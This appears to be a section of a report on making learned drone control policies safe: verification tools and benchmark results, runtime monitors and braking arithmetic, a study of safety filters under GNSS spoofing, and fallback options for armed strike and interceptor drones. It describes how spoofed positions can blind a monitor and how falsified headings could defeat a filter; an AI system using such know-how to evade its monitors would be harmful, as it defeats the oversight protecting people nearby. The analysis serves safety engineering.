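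*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces the excess by applying branch and bound to the network and the equations of motion together. Its tool, CLIPPER, handled 10 of 12 standard problems, while the best of the five other tools tested handled 8. The table shows four of the problems.

| System | State variables | Neurons in hidden layers | Simulated time | Fastest successful calculation |
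|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car steering to a goal | 4 | 500 | 10 s | 13 s |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 192 | 3 s | 2.4 s |
| Simplified aeroplane | 12 | 220 | 2 s | 15 s, but the requirement is false |
| Quadrotor reaching a set altitude | 12 | 192 | 5 s | None |

No tool could prove that the quadrotor would reach the right altitude within five seconds when its starting position and speed could each vary by 0.4 units in every direction. Akinwande and colleagues used versions of the problems that advance in fixed time steps, so a tool that failed on these might still succeed on the original continuous versions.

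Adversarial training may make a policy easier to verify. Two of the problems use the same robot and obstacle, but only one of the controllers was trained adversarially. CLIPPER took 865 seconds for the ordinary controller and 106 seconds for the adversarially trained one. CORA, a rival tool, took 265 and 7 seconds respectively.

The controllers in these problems receive the exact state. To cover spoofing, a verifier would have to include every permitted false observation at every step, which would make the boxes even larger. A proof over fixed time steps also does not cover the drone's position between steps, and a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels two metres in a step of a tenth of a second.

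Safety is even harder to prove with camera input. Akinwande and colleagues describe earlier work on an automatic braking system whose state consists only of distance and speed. In that work, researchers could analyse at most three control steps together. They divided the possible states into 10,000 cells, and 39% were neither proved safe nor shown to be unsafe.

A Lyapunov function avoids the problem of the growing boxes. It assigns a number to every state, like the height of each point in a valley. If a verifier proves that every step from within a region lowers this number and stays in the region, then the system keeps moving towards the bottom however long it runs. The 2026 competition included 80 problems of this type for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions. The two best tools settled all 80, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples, and no other tool proved any. The problems used a small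 network to approximate the quadrotor's equations of motion, so the proofs apply only to that approximation.

### How a runtime monitor works

A monitor can protect a drone even if nobody can prove anything about its policy. The policy flies the drone until the monitor detects that a safety condition is about to fail and switches control to a simple, trusted controller. Engineers only have to prove that the monitor switches in time and that the simple controller can keep the drone safe from that point.

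Suppose a drone flies towards a building at 20 metres a second. Its backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared and needs a tenth of a second to respond:

switching distance = 20 × 0.1 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 42 metres

If the monitor switches to the backup controller at 42 metres or more, the drone stops in time whatever the policy was about to do. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in flight, so its backup controller has to turn or climb, and the monitor needs a different formula.

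The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s works on this principle. It continually predicts the path of an emergency recovery, in which the jet rolls level and pulls up, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the recovery is about to become impossible, the system takes control and flies it. Engineers designed it for pilots who had lost consciousness or their sense of direction, but the calculation is the same when a learned policy is flying. The filter tested on the X-62A alters individual commands instead of taking over completely.

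A monitor can also check the policy's inputs. Simply comparing them with the values seen in training could have flagged the estimates that probably made the Dutch interceptor turn away from its target.

Engineers can only monitor conditions that they can write down, such as distance, altitude, speed and the borders of a permitted area. No comparably simple formula distinguishes a military truck from an ambulance, so a monitor for target choice would need its own recognition network, which would also make errors.

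### Two filters under false satellite positions

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares two monitors for simulated delivery drones. It uses the same routes, three speed commands and 100-metre limit for a near-collision as Zongo and colleagues' study. About 65 drones flew in each run, under a policy trained with accurate positions.

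The drones received this observation:

observation = (1 − R) × true state + R × false state

The false state could again be wrong by up to 60 metres in each horizontal direction, and a simulated opponent chose the errors that best hid a danger. At R = 0.5, each position could be wrong by 30 metres in each direction at every step. This setup is closer to real spoofing than the earlier study's, where each observation had an independent chance of being false.

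Both monitors assume an error level, Rmax, and calculate the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the readings. At an Rmax of 0.7, this calculation moves two neighbouring drones up to 42 metres towards each other in each direction. The monitors then use the result differently.

The action filter calculates a safety margin, shown here for two drones on the same line:

h = distance² − 100² − α × distance × closing speed

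The filter blocks any action that would reduce h by more than 20% in the next second. Suppose one drone is 200 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres a second. With α at 5 seconds, h is 20,000, so it must be at least 16,000 a second later. If the drone behind holds its speed, h falls to 16,600, which the filter allows. If it speeds up by one step, h falls to about 13,350, and the filter blocks the action.

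The observation filter gives the policy the most dangerous situation as its observation, and the policy then chooses the action. The table shows the average number of near-collisions per run over 100 runs, with Rmax at 0.7.

| Error level R | No filter | Observation filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Across all error levels, observation filtering cut the average from 0.24 to 0.02. The average minimum distance between drones rose from 250 to 375 metres. With accurate signals, the filter seems to have done harm, as there were eight near-collisions in 100 runs with it and two without it. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. But a more cautious filter, with Rmax at 1, also did worse than no filter when signals were accurate, so false alarms probably do some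 harm.

The action filter made no measurable difference. At its most cautious setting, it overrode nearly every decision when the errors were small, without making the drones safer. With α at 20 seconds, it did worse than no filter. Zongo and Wei's explanation is that the filter looked only one second ahead, so it interrupted the series of speed changes that the policy had learned to use to resolve conflicts.

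They add that an action filter can still be preferable where a regulator requires a proof, because the filter's guarantee does not depend on the policy. In these simulations, however, near-collisions continued even though an action that satisfied the rule almost always existed. One possible reason is that the filter's prediction includes only the drone's own speed change, but the drone's neighbour can also change speed in the same second.

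Zongo and Wei did not test the observation filter with a hardened policy or compare it with other kinds of monitor. They also assumed that headings were accurate. They warn that an opponent who could falsify headings might defeat the filter by making a head-on approach look like a crossing.

### When the monitor reads the spoofed signal

If the monitor uses the same false position as the policy, it may not react. Suppose spoofing makes the building in the braking example appear 60 metres further away than it is. The drone hits the building while the monitor still reads 60 metres, well above the switching distance of 42 metres.

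Dash and colleagues, who developed ARMOR, object that monitors that block actions from a predefined unsafe set can miss an unsafe action under spoofing, because it can appear to be within the safe limits. Zongo and colleagues object that filters based on a safety margin often need the true state, which is missing when satellite navigation is unreliable.

Engineers can give the monitor a sensor that the opponent has not disturbed. A laser rangefinder measures the distance to the building directly, so a false satellite position does not affect the measurement. But the monitor has to read the rangefinder separately, because if software first merges the laser and satellite readings into one estimate, the false position can corrupt that estimate.

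Two sensors can also disagree without the monitor being able to tell which one is wrong. The monitor could always act on the more dangerous reading, which prevents collisions as long as one sensor is right. But an opponent could then stop the mission by making either sensor report an obstacle that isn't there.

A second option is to widen the margin to allow for position error. If the error is at most 60 metres, the monitor should brake at 102 metres instead of 42. This restores the guarantee, but the drone can no longer fly close to buildings, which may rule out flying in a city.

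The wider margin also fails if the true error exceeds the assumed limit. When Zongo and Wei set Rmax at only 0.1, near-collisions remained common at error levels of 0.25 and above. A spoofer who can shift a position by two kilometres makes any practical margin useless. The monitor could stop using satellite signals and rely on inertial sensors, because engineers can limit their drift in advance. If the drift were 25 metres a minute, the figure given earlier for a fighter, the margin would have to grow at the same rate.

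The fallback should not depend on the disturbed sensor either. A drone that responds to suspected spoofing by using satellite positioning to hover in place will follow the false signal. It could instead climb using its air-pressure sensor and gyroscopes, if the air above is known to be clear.

### A safe fallback for an armed drone

A delivery drone in trouble can hover, land or fly home, but all three are riskier for an armed drone. If it hovers near the front, it is an easy target. If it lands, an enemy may capture the weapon and the policy's weights. Flying home requires navigation, which may have just failed. The drone could also destroy itself, but the explosion or debris may hit people below.

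Designers can separate control of the weapon from control of the aircraft. On a reusable drone that carries bombs, the monitor can block their release while another controller flies the aircraft. A one-way strike drone carries its warhead into the target, so the monitor would have to disarm the fuse and steer the drone to a place where its impact would do little harm. The drone's position estimate may be too inaccurate to find such a place.

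Under the US directive on autonomous weapons, a system that cannot complete an engagement within its set limits of time and area must end it or seek further input from an operator. Jamming may block contact with the operator, so that the system can only end the engagement. This is usually safer for a drone attacking a vehicle, because the commander can try again later, but an interceptor that breaks off may let an attack drone reach a block of flats. The interceptor's designers have to weigh that harm against the harm from hitting the wrong aircraft, and the balance may differ between a city under attack and airspace full of civilian traffic.

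Any fallback also works only if it starts early enough. If a strike drone dives at 50 metres a second and needs 150 metres to pull out, the monitor must act at least three seconds before impact. If the camera first shows an ambulance later than that, the monitor cannot prevent the crash, but it may still have time to disarm the warhead.
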